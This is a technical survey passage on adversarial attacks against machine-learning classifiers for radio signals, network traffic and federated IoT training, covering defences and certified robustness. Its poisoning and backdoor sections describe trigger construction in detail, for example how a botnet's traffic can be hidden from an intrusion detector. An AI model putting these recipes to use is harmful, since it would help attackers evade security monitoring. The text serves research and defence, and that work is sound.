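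Knowing only a network's structure can still make a black-box attack much stronger, because the attacker can train a surrogate with the same structure. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) inferred the structure from a GPU's magnetic field, trained such a surrogate, and transferred adversarial examples from it to the target. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler likewise found in tests on wireless signals that FGSM did much more damage when the surrogate shared the target's structure. The benefit isn't always that large. Huckelberry and colleagues tried surrogates with two different structures, and both agreed with the image classifier about equally often.

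Manufacturers often put the same model in every unit of a product, so an attacker could buy one, measure it and use the results against the others. CoarseHammer needs only the model's structure, so this kind of leak is also useful for memory attacks.

### What defences cost on a small device

Some defences run the model many times per input. Randomized smoothing, for example, takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Huckelberry and colleagues' slowest board took about 0.24 seconds per query and their fastest about 0.036. With 200 runs per input, one answer would take 49 seconds on the slowest board, which could be too long for a doorbell camera, and about 7 seconds on the fastest.

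Energy use would also rise about 200-fold. The gesture recogniser's battery, which lasted 12.9 days without an attack, would last about an hour and a half, if the chip could keep up. A defence like this would shorten battery life far more than the sponge inputs did.

Cleaning the input first takes less computation, but sometimes still too much. Feature squeezing compares the model's outputs before and after simplifying the image, so it needs to run the model at least twice. PixelDefend reconstructs each image with a second neural network, which was so large that Costa and Pinto could test it only on their smallest images.

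Adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples, adds no computation once the device is in use, but it lowers accuracy on normal inputs. In Costa and Pinto's tests, the 8-bit person detector's accuracy on these inputs fell from 91.0% to 78.5%.

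## Corrupted training data and hidden triggers

Attackers can corrupt a model before anyone uses it, because they can influence much of its training data. Intrusion detectors learn from traffic on networks that attackers also use. Radio receivers record whatever is on the air, including an attacker's transmissions. Many IoT devices run in unguarded places and rarely receive security updates. An attacker who takes one over controls the data it contributes.

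Poisoning degrades a model through its training data. Attackers can also use that data to plant a backdoor, without having to change the finished model as they do when they plant one by flipping bits in memory. For example, an attacker could add pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker to a training set and label them as speed limit signs. The sticker would then act as a trigger, causing the finished model to read stop signs that have it as speed limit signs.

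An attacker's options depend heavily on who labels the data. Someone who tampers with a dataset before publishing it can change the labels as well as the inputs, while an attacker who only sends packets or radio waves has to accept whatever label the collector assigns. Adesina and colleagues point out that a wireless attacker can't edit the training data directly and has to influence it over the air.

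### Teaching an intrusion detector to ignore a botnet

Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who can't change labels in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*. The attacker's software can open extra connections on the monitored network but can't alter or remove existing traffic. The attacker also has a small labelled sample of similar traffic. The classifier receives statistics for each computer and destination port over 30 seconds, such as the number of connections and the total bytes sent.

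The attacker first works out which statistics matter most to the classifier. They can do this by querying the classifier, but a decision tree trained on the attacker's own sample worked at least as well on average and needed no contact with the target. For each of the top eight statistics, the attacker then picks the 95th-percentile value in malicious traffic. High values suit an attacker who can only add connections, because adding them can raise counts and totals but not lower them.

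These eight values may not correspond to any possible traffic. The attacker therefore searches the malicious sample for the data point closest to them, and then for the run of consecutive connections that best reproduces that point. This run is the trigger, and because its connections are real, the attacker doesn't have to construct valid packets from statistics.

Finally, the attacker's software repeats the trigger connections amid harmless traffic, and the collector labels all of it as harmless. The classifier learns to associate the trigger connections with harmless traffic, so the attacker can later hide botnet traffic by adding them to it.

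On recorded botnet traffic, poisoning 0.1% of the training data hid up to 70% of the malicious test points from a classifier built from decision trees. With 1% poisoned, the success rate reached 95%. The F1 score on clean data fell by less than 4 percentage points on average, so an operator might not notice the attack. The attack was much weaker when the classifier used features that a separate neural network had learned from the connections, succeeding 6.6% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned and 63.4% with 10%.

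*PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) builds triggers from new packets instead of copying old connections. The attacker inserts short bursts of packets into harmless traffic, timed to fit between the real ones. If the next real packet is 50 milliseconds away and the trigger packets are 10 milliseconds apart, at most five fit. Chathoth and Lee report that the attack worked when the attacker controlled only one device and poisoned 1% or less of the training data. They assume the attacker knows which features the detector uses but not what kind of model it is.

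### Finding the trigger and pruning it

The simplest defence is to check where the data came from. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site or imitate a genuine dataset's site. Checking the original publisher's checksum would expose an altered copy, but not a dataset that was poisoned from the start. It also wouldn't stop Severi and colleagues' attack, in which the poisoned records describe real traffic from the right network.

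Looking for unusual records doesn't work well either. When Severi and colleagues ran a standard anomaly detector on their poisoned data, its F1 score was below 2%. Chathoth and Lee had little success finding their trigger with activation clustering, which groups training examples by the values they produce inside the network and looks for a suspicious group.

Høyheim and colleagues group examples by how much each feature contributes to the output. Their method applies to networks whose output, before the final step, is a linear function of the input in the neighbourhood of any one example. The contribution of feature j to the output for example i is

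$$\phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij}\, x_{ij}$$

where x_ij is the feature's value and β_ij its slope. They planted a backdoor using a packet's time-to-live, a counter that limits how many routers it can pass through. Suppose this feature has a slope of −0.05 and a value of 100 in the poisoned flows. It then contributes −5 to the score for "malicious". If it contributes almost nothing in most other flows, the poisoned ones form a separate group and an analyst can see which feature sets them apart.

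The method then finds the weights leading out of that feature that the network uses mainly when the trigger is present, and prunes them without retraining. Høyheim and colleagues report that this eliminated the backdoor without worsening results on normal traffic.

The defender needs data that contain the trigger, though having it in 1% of the examples was enough in these experiments. An analyst also has to decide whether a dominant feature is a backdoor or a legitimate predictor. The planted trigger was fairly easy to isolate because it always set a feature to a fixed value. A trigger spread over eight statistics whose values also depend on the surrounding traffic would probably be harder to find and prune.

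### Triggers in radio signals

A simple rotation can serve as a trigger in radio signals. In *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019) trained a modulation classifier to tell 16-QAM from 8PSK. They poisoned the training data by rotating some 16-QAM signals by a fixed angle in the I/Q plane and labelling them as 8PSK. With 10% of the samples poisoned, the classifier labelled more than 90% of rotated 16-QAM signals as 8PSK at every noise level tested, while its accuracy on clean signals hardly changed.

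According to Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, the attacker doesn't need to know the channel. But a real channel rotates signals, as the trigger does. Unless the receiver corrects for this, the channel could cancel the trigger or produce it by accident.

One defence is to rotate the training signals at random so that no angle stands out, but this cut accuracy on clean signals from 80% to 52%, and to 37% when the receiver also rotated incoming signals. A statistical outlier test missed small numbers of poisoned samples. Clustering the network's internal values separated clean from poisoned samples with over 98% accuracy. However, the final step of this method was a classifier trained on samples already labelled as clean or poisoned, and a defender wouldn't have those labels.

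Clustering failed against a newer trigger that Salmi and Bogucka (2026) simulated in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*. The trigger is the distortion from a transmitter's power amplifier, which cuts off any peak above a fixed limit. The attacker slightly raises samples that are already near the limit, so the amplifier clips them. With 5% of the signals poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time. The rotation attack needed 12% of the signals poisoned to match that.

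Salmi and Bogucka tried two other defences. Neural Cleanse looks for a label that an unusually small added pattern can force, and it flagged nothing. STRIP disturbs an input and checks whether the model's prediction stays unusually constant, but clean and triggered signals gave almost the same result. Amplifier distortion looks much like what ordinary transmitters produce, which probably explains why all three defences failed.

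The attack is less physical than its name suggests. The attacker still has to change the labels of the recorded samples, though not the samples themselves, and the simulation added the trigger directly to the test signals, with no separate channel or timing error. Both radio attacks depend on false labels, so a collector who records known transmitters and protects the labels would block them, but not an attack that leaves the labels unchanged.

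### False signals during spectrum sensing

Some radios share a frequency band with a licensed user and transmit only when the band is free. Such a radio listens briefly at the start of each time slot, and a neural network predicts from recent measurements whether the slot is free. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, simulated an attacker who transmits only during these listening periods.

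The attacker first learns to predict when the radio's transmissions will succeed, by noting when the receiver sends an acknowledgement. Then, while the radio is collecting data for retraining, the attacker transmits at the start of slots that are probably free. The radio records high power in slots whose correct label is "free", and learns that high power doesn't always mean a busy channel.

After retraining, the radio transmitted in 31.6% of slots instead of 19.6%, often in slots that were already in use. The share of its transmissions that succeeded fell from 96.94% to 60.76%. Its throughput (successful transmissions divided by free slots) fell less, from 98.96% to 87.27%. The same false signals cut throughput to 3.13% when sent during normal operation, because they made the radio classify free slots as busy. Poisoning is the weaker attack, but its effect continues after the attacker stops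 transmitting.

To defend itself, the radio deliberately makes a few wrong decisions, such as staying silent in a slot that is clearly free. This corrupts the data the attacker learns from. Throughput under the live attack recovered to 76.04%. Sagduyu and colleagues expect the defence to help against poisoning too, because both attacks start from the same prediction.

### When many devices train one model

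In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the changes to the model's parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates and sends back the new model. This saves bandwidth and keeps private data on the devices, but the server can't inspect the data for poison or triggers.

A few malicious devices can badly damage a jointly trained model. In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) simulated ten oilfield sites training an intrusion detector for 15 classes of IoT traffic. When two sites reversed their updates and multiplied them by four, the average F1 score fell from 70.6% to 9.1%. If all honest updates were equal to u, the eight honest sites would contribute 8u and the two attackers −8u, so the model would learn nothing.

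Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme updates. One such rule, the coordinate-wise median, takes the middle value for each parameter separately. Suppose four honest devices propose changes of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 to one parameter, and an attacker proposes 9.00. The average is 1.89, but the median is 0.12. If the attacker proposes −9.00 instead, the median is 0.11, so here the attacker can move it by only 0.01.

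The median is reliable only when most of the devices in a round are honest, which may not be the case if the server uses only some of the devices each time. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (Pham, Dayaratne and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 radios, 30 of them malicious, with ten chosen at random per round. By chance, at least six of the ten will be malicious in about 4% of rounds. The median failed when attackers had a majority, as did the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. Pham and colleagues propose simulating attacks on the server and rejecting updates that resemble the simulated malicious ones. This defence doesn't require an honest majority, but it does require clean labelled data and a good guess at the type of attack.

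### Unequal data and adaptive attackers

Devices with different data send different updates, which lets an attacker shift the median further. If the four honest values were −0.4, 0, 0.3 and 0.9, the attacker could set the median anywhere from 0 to 0.3. Taking the median also discards the update from an honest device that has learned something the others haven't.

*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) measured this drawback on image classification with unequal data and three malicious devices out of ten. When the attackers sent loud random noise, plain averaging was 9.4% accurate, no better than guessing, and the median was 71.3% accurate. When they sent small changes that were hard to notice, averaging was 68.1% accurate and the median only 49.2%, so using the median was worse than having no defence. Al-Masri's own rule reduces an update's weight only if the update is clearly further from the median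 than most. It was 72.4% accurate against the noise and 68.5% against the small changes, but neither attack was tailored to it.

*DP2Guard* (2025) describes an adaptive attacker that simulates the server's filtering rule and adjusts the malicious update until it passes. Aljumaily and colleagues tested such an attacker against their own filter, PVBRF-ID, which compares each site's update with one computed from a small clean dataset and rejects updates that are too large or point too far in the wrong direction. Their attacker stays just inside both limits. The first three columns of the table give average F1 scores. The last column gives the share of triggered attack traffic that passed as normal after two sites planted a backdoor. All values are percentages. Multi-Krum keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, and clipping shrinks large updates after the filter accepts them.

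| Aggregation rule | No attack | Two sites reverse their updates | Three adaptive sites | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.6 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 69.0 | 65.0 | 59.7 | 5.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 69.0 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 40.1 |
| PVBRF-ID | 70.8 | 69.6 | 57.1 | 100 |
| PVBRF-ID with clipping | 69.7 | 68.8 | 64.1 | 99.3 |

Multi-Krum's 69.3% probably makes it look better than it is, because the adaptive attacker targeted PVBRF-ID's limits rather than multi-Krum's. Multi-Krum's backdoor figure is an average over ten runs; the backdoor worked completely in five of them and hardly at all in the others.

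PVBRF-ID needed the clean dataset. When it compared updates with the previous round's combined update instead, two adaptive attackers gradually shifted that reference until the filter rejected 85% of updates from honest clients, and the F1 score fell to 1.2%.

Backdoors passed the filter because their updates are small and point in roughly the right direction. Adding noise and a further limit on the combined update reduced backdoor success to 15% but also lowered F1 by about 3 percentage points. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) proposes tracking updates over time to catch attackers whose updates look acceptable in any single round.

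PVBRF-ID also publishes cryptographic records that let anyone check that the servers included every accepted update. The records guard against a server that drops contributions, but they don't prevent a malicious site from registering a poisoned update.

Strict filtering can also exclude honest sites. Multi-Krum accepted 93.5% of updates from the third of sites with the most typical traffic, but only 40.7% from the most unusual third. The unusual sites may be the only ones that have seen a rare attack, and learning about such attacks is one of the main reasons to train together. PVBRF-ID accepted more than 99% of updates from each group with a loose size limit, but only 33.7% from the unusual sites with a much tighter one.

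## Training for robustness and proving limits on attacks

Developers can make a model more robust by training it on adversarial examples, but this does not guarantee that it will resist an attack. They can also add a procedure that provably gives the same answer for every perturbation up to a certain size, though the guarantees available so far cover only small perturbations.

### Adversarial training

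Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss on the most damaging version of each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i \in S}\; L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

Here N is the number of training examples and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximisation is an attack, usually a few steps of PGD, and the outer minimisation trains the model on the result. The model changes during training, so the attack must be rerun each time an example comes up. With seven PGD steps, each training step takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

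*SafeAMC* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2021) used perturbations at a PSR of −20 dB to adversarially train two modulation classifiers, a version of VT-CNN2 and the deeper ResNet. The dataset has 24 modulation schemes, and its weakest signals have a hundredth of the noise's power, so accuracy is fairly low even without an attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent under a white-box PGD attack.

| Classifier and training | No attack | PSR −25 dB | PSR −20 dB | PSR −15 dB |
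|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary | 60.8 | 24.6 | 17.7 | 10.6 |
| ResNet, adversarial | 36.1 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 28.6 |
| VT-CNN2, ordinary | 45.2 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| VT-CNN2, adversarial | 37.2 | 29.2 | 25.1 | 13.7 |

After adversarial training, the attack had almost no effect on ResNet, but the model's accuracy on clean signals fell by 25 percentage points. If all errors are equally bad and attacks come at −20 dB, adversarial training is worthwhile for ResNet only when more than about 63% of signals are under attack. For VT-CNN2, the threshold is about 29%. A spectrum monitor that is rarely attacked would do better with the ordinary ResNet.

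Training on stronger perturbations didn't always help. A ResNet trained at −15 dB was slightly less accurate than one trained at −20 dB, even under attacks at −15 dB. Maroto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

On an easier dataset, adversarial training left VT-CNN2 unable to tell 16-QAM from 64-QAM. Maroto and colleagues suspect that the perturbations were strong enough to turn one scheme into the other. If so, the perturbed examples had the wrong labels, and the limit on perturbations should depend on the modulation.

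There is also some evidence that adversarial training teaches useful features. For modulation, unlike for photographs, researchers can use statistical theory to work out what an ideal classifier would do if it knew the noise. To make a signal look like BPSK to that classifier, an attacker would move each symbol towards the nearest valid BPSK point. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network did this to some extent, while those computed on the ordinary network seemed to move symbols in random directions.

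### Training on traffic that could exist

For network traffic, the set S should contain only changes that real packets can produce, because training on feature values that no flow can have protects against attacks that cannot happen.

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy without making a model more robust to real attacks if it simulates changes that an attacker couldn't make. Suppose the best sign of malware is the number of bytes the server sends back, which the attacker can't control. If the training attack can change that number, the model learns to rely on it less and loses accuracy.

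Jin and Apostolaki use PANTS, their generator of valid adversarial packet sequences, to avoid this. They train a classifier normally, then for several rounds generate adversarial flows against it, add these to the training data and train it further. They also keep the generated flows that failed to fool the classifier, because these lie close to the decision boundary and help refine it. PANTS produces about 1.7 examples a second, which is fast enough for a classifier that operators rarely retrain.

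The same procedure with PGD examples, which needn't correspond to valid traffic, didn't make the classifiers more robust. Standard adversarial training with PGD made them more robust but less accurate. Adding realistic, non-adversarial synthetic traffic hardly improved robustness, so the benefit of PANTS didn't come simply from having more data.

Jin and Apostolaki report that PANTS made classifiers 52.7% more robust on average. This must be a relative fall in attack success rates, not a fall in percentage points, because one attack had a median success rate of only about 10% to begin with. For example, an attack that succeeded 40% of the time before would now succeed about 19%.

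The average covers three attacks: PANTS itself, whose success fell by 57.65%, Amoeba (49.98%) and BAP (50.52%). Amoeba trained a new agent against each retrained classifier, so it could adapt. Classifiers trained on Amoeba's examples instead of PANTS's were only 21.76% more robust on average, and most of that gain was against Amoeba.

The protection also extended to attackers stronger than those used in training. One classifier was trained against attackers who could delay a flow by 20%, pad 20% of its packets and insert 20 more. This made it 72% more robust against an attacker with twice these limits who could also split packets.

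Accuracy on ordinary traffic dropped slightly, although Jin and Apostolaki say it didn't. The lowest accuracy among their VPN detectors fell from 89.0% to 86.0%, and among their app classifiers from 76.7% to 74.0%. The highest accuracies fell by less than one point. They don't claim that the classifiers resist every attack, since all these tests cover only particular attacks.

### Voting over noisy copies

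Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that this answer cannot change for any perturbation with an ℓ₂ norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

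R is the certified radius. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value, p_A is the winning answer's share of the votes, and p_B is the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

The proof works because a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes must stay the same. With two possible answers, the winner's share after the move is at least

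$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the winner has 90% of the votes. A perturbation of length 0.1 can reduce this to 81% at worst, and one of length 0.2 to 69%. At a length of 0.32, the winner could lose its majority, so this is the certified radius.

The proof makes no assumptions about the model, so it applies to networks of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius, because some model with the same shares would change its answer just outside the proven radius. In practice, a program has to estimate the shares from a limited number of copies, so it uses a cautious lower bound for p_A and abstains if that bound doesn't exceed one half.

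Noise also makes the task harder. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images without an attack, and on 49% it was right with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Another smoothed classifier was right on 44% of images without an attack, and on 12% it was right with a certified radius of at least 3.

### What the radius means for radio

Kim and colleagues used randomized smoothing to defend a modulation classifier against their channel-aware attacks, and reported that training on noisy signals made the attacks less effective. The robustness certificate applies to the signal the receiver records, so it holds regardless of the channel the perturbation passed through.

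Consider a 2-by-128 grid of I/Q samples, which contains 256 numbers, with an average power of 1 per number. The signal's squared norm is then 256. With σ = 0.25 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is

$$R = \frac{0.25}{2}(1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32$$

The squared radius is about 0.103, so the largest perturbation covered has a PSR of 0.103/256, or about −34 dB. The added noise has a power of 0.25² = 0.0625 per number, only 12 dB below the signal. The classifier therefore has to tolerate noise more than 150 times as powerful as any perturbation it is certified against.

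The difference arises because the noise spreads over 256 directions, while the attacker can put all the power into one. The noise's typical size in any single direction is 0.25, which is close to the radius.

Many of the attacks on modulation classifiers use a PSR near −10 dB, about 250 times the power that this certificate covers. Even a 99.9% majority would only raise the limit to about −26 dB. To certify −10 dB with the original vote shares, the added noise would have to be 12 dB stronger than the signal, and hardly any classifier would still get 90% of the votes right with that much noise. The smoothed classifier might still withstand a −10 dB attack, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

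For a recording with eight times as many samples, the same radius corresponds to a PSR of −43 dB. However, Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise before they become unrecognisable. Longer radio recordings may also tolerate more noise, which would allow a higher σ.

### Guarantees for packets

Distance is a poor measure of how much an attacker has changed a flow. If a classifier reads packet sizes in order and a flow starts with packets of 120, 80 and 1,400 bytes, padding the third packet by 100 bytes moves the input by a distance of 100. Inserting a 200-byte dummy packet at the front shifts every later packet by one place, so the first three sizes become 200, 120 and 80, a distance of more than 1,300 from the original. A ball large enough to include the dummy packet would also include many impossible flows, such as ones with packets smaller than the data they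 carry.

*BARS* (2023), an earlier method for certifying traffic classifiers, adapts the noise to features of very different types. But its guarantee covers changes to the features rather than to the packets, and Jin and Apostolaki point out that inserting one packet can easily move a flow outside the certified region.

Random deletion handles inserted packets better than Gaussian noise does. Suppose software makes many copies of a flow, deleting each packet with 80% probability, and the classifier votes over the copies. If an attacker inserts one dummy packet, 80% of the copies lose it and are indistinguishable from copies of the original flow. An answer that had 90% of the votes therefore keeps at least 72%. It keeps at least 58% with two dummy packets and at least 46% with three, so a majority is guaranteed only for up to two. The drawback is that each copy keeps only about a fifth of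 the packets for the classifier to use.

Real attackers can insert, pad and delay packets in the same flow. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed *CertTA* to cover such combinations with a single guarantee. Its random copies include both additive changes (padding and delay) and discrete ones (such as inserted packets). The researchers tested it on six traffic classifiers and two datasets, against three types of attack. They report much stronger guarantees than those of three baselines, including *BARS* and a deletion method called RS-Del, with very little loss of accuracy on clean traffic.

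Yan and colleagues also paired CertTA with an anomaly detector. This makes evasion harder because small changes to a flow tend to fall within CertTA's guarantee and large ones make the flow look abnormal. They report that the combination blocked a consistently high share of attacks, whatever their strength.

### Adding noise only where the attacker has control

Some new intrusion detectors convert a network flow's features to text and use a language model to classify the flow. Li (2026) certifies the robustness of two such detectors in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. The method adds noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes and TCP flags. These features make up 14 of the 25 in the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset and 25 of the 82 in HIKARI-2021.

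The table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of flows that the detector classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value. Each certificate used a noise level of 0.25 and 200 votes. The larger radius (0.187 for CIC-IDS-2018 and 0.25 for HIKARI-2021) covers an attacker who shifts every controllable feature by up to 0.05 on its normalised scale.

| Dataset and language model | Ordinary training, radius 0.05 | Training with noise, radius 0.05 | Training with noise, larger radius |
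|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 20.6 | 76.2 | 69.4 |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 14.4 | 67.5 | 55.0 |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 33.3 | 81.7 | 65.0 |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 100 | 100 |

Without noise in training, three of the four detectors did no better than guessing. On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, using four noisy copies of each training example instead of two raised certified accuracy at the smaller radius from at most 10% to 76% and 69%. On CIC-IDS-2018, the same change lowered LLaMA3-8B's certified accuracy at that radius to 61%. Li trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

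Adding noise only to controllable features raised certified accuracy by up to 72 percentage points, but mainly because the models had been trained on that type of noise. Compared with models trained with noise on every feature, the gain on CIC-IDS-2018 was 19 points for LLaMA3-8B and 4 for Qwen3-8B. On HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B did better with noise on every feature, reaching 99% certified accuracy.

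Noise on every feature also gives a broader guarantee. Li's certificate assumes that features the attacker can't directly control stay fixed, but changing one packet often changes them too. For example, delaying a packet changes the average gap between packets over the whole flow, a feature that Li doesn't count as directly controllable in CIC-IDS-2018. Even a small delay can therefore fall outside the guarantee.

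The certificates in the table also never cover a changed TCP flag, although the attacker controls the flags. Switching a flag on or off changes its value by 1, and 200 votes at this noise level can't certify a radius above 0.456, even if they are unanimous.

Li also measured empirical robustness by transferring attacks from a surrogate model. With shifts of up to 0.05, smoothing lowered the attack success rate from 16.0% to 8.6% on CIC-IDS-2018 and from 4.0% to 1.6% on HIKARI-2021. These rates count only flows that the detector classified correctly without an attack. The attack was weak even without smoothing, so the test was not very demanding.

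The certified figure is a lower limit on robustness, and the empirical figure is an upper limit. For Qwen3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, the smoothed detector classified 79% of flows correctly without an attack. It still classified about 91% of those correctly under attack, or roughly 72% of all flows. The certificate guarantees 55%. The share that would survive the best possible attack of this size, with the other features fixed, is probably between 55% and 72%.

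Running an 8-billion-parameter model 200 times for each flow is too slow for live traffic, as Li acknowledges.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that changes to the input within a certified radius won't change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Li trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another, where its accuracy was 33.3%, no better than guessing among three classes. The detector never abstained, so its wrong answers also had certified radii.

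An attacker who perturbs an input beyond its certified radius can cause a misclassification that itself has a large certified radius. The defender computes the radius from the input that arrives, and a large enough perturbation can push that input deep into the wrong class, where the votes are nearly unanimous. A large radius therefore isn't evidence that nobody has tampered with the input.

Many physical attacks, such as stickers on road signs, exceed any practical radius. For images, a radius of 1 allows a single pixel value to change by 255, or 1,000 values to change by only 8 each.

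The guarantee is also statistical. Li's certificates have a confidence level of 99.9%, so up to one in a thousand could be invalid by chance. A detector that certified a million flows a day could issue up to 1,000 invalid certificates daily.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the word "guaranteed" can create a security risk, because users may expect more protection than the mathematics provides. They add that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification methods. For sensor and network data, a useful criterion would be whether the certified set contains the changes a real attacker can make. A radio operator would need a radius of 0.32 converted into decibels to interpret it.

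## Detecting and filtering attacks, and testing those defences

An operator who can't retrain a classifier can add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs or a filter that cleans every input before it reaches the classifier. Unlike randomized smoothing, these defences don't provide a certificate of robustness. The evidence for them is that they withstood particular attacks, so its strength depends on how strong those attacks were.

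### Refusing unfamiliar signals

An ordinary classifier always picks one of its known classes, even for an input unlike anything in its training data. Neural rejection lets it refuse. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, a letter first published in 2021, added it to VT-CNN2, the modulation classifier that Sadeghi and Larsson had attacked. They take the values ξ from the network's last feature layer and pass them to a second classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), which computes a score for each modulation scheme:

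$$S(\xi) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert \xi - \xi_i \rVert^2\right) + b$$

Here ξ_i is a stored training example with weight α_i, y_i is 1 if the example belongs to the scheme and −1 if it doesn't, and γ and b are constants. The exponential is 1 when the new signal is identical to the stored example and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. A signal far from every stored example therefore scores low for every scheme, and the system rejects it if its highest score is below a threshold.

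Adversarial signals tend to end up far away because the perturbation's effect grows from layer to layer. The effect of random noise of the same power doesn't grow this way.

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the system refused 10% of the clean signals it would otherwise have classified correctly. They then ran a one-step gradient attack that took the SVM and its threshold into account. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, counting a refused adversarial signal as correct:

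| Modulation | No defence, PNR −10 dB | Rejection, PNR −10 dB | No defence, PNR 0 dB | Rejection, PNR 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 1.9 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| BPSK | 64.4 | 65.5 | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| 64-QAM | 12.7 | 59.1 | 0.4 | 34.4 |
| CPFSK | 65.7 | 97.8 | 1.6 | 34.5 |
| PAM4 (four amplitude levels) | 86.3 | 82.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 |

*A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* reports that rejection made the classifier almost 20% more accurate under universal perturbations as strong as the noise. Rejection helped with most modulation schemes, but QPSK and BPSK still had almost no protection once perturbations reached that strength.

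Whether a refusal to classify should count as correct depends on the attacker's goal. A transmitter hiding its modulation from an eavesdropper has succeeded if the eavesdropper's classifier returns no label. Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that the eavesdropper at least learns that something is wrong and doesn't waste effort on decoding.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs. In 10,000 inputs, it catches 0.99 attacks and wrongly flags 99.99 normal inputs on average. That is about 101 false alarms for each attack caught, so fewer than 1% of the flagged inputs are attacks.

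Catching every attack would hardly help, because there would still be 100 false alarms per attack. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce this to about one false alarm per attack, while the 10% refusal rate used for neural rejection would raise it to about 1,000.

A false alarm matters little if the system can try again. A spectrum monitor can classify the next stretch of the same transmission, but a firewall that blocks a legitimate connection does real harm. A defender can also wait for several alarms in a row before acting, because an attacker who perturbs a long transmission affects many consecutive inputs. False alarms cluster in practice, since one burst of ordinary interference can set off several, so three in a row are more common than the one in a million expected if alarms were independent and each had a 1% chance of being false.

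### Restoring the signal first

A denoising autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers and reconstructs the input from them. During training it receives noisy signals and learns to output the clean originals, so it should keep what clean signals have in common and drop the rest. An early radio defence, described in *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training* (2019), used an autoencoder to pre-train the classifier's weights rather than to filter its inputs.

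Diffusion models remove noise in many small steps. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) explains that in DiffPure, the standard diffusion-based defence for images, the defender first adds random noise to the image and then runs the model to remove both the noise and the perturbation. The noise must be strong enough to mask the perturbation without erasing the original content.

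*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* adapts the idea to modulation classification. In training, the network receives a mixture of a clean signal x and noise n,

$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,n$$

and learns to predict x. In use, the defender adds no noise. They feed in the received signal, tell the network to treat it as a mixture with, say, t = 0.85, and classify the prediction. A lower t means stronger cleaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 24 modulation schemes, where ε is the largest change to any I/Q value:

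| Attack | t = 0.70 | t = 0.80 | t = 0.85 | t = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.4 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 39.0 | 45.0 | 42.3 | 37.9 |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 36.7 | 38.6 | 37.1 | 34.1 |
| AutoAttack, ε = 0.1 | 32.3 | 41.0 | 46.7 | 49.3 |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 34.2 | 50.5 | 60.1 | 71.5 |

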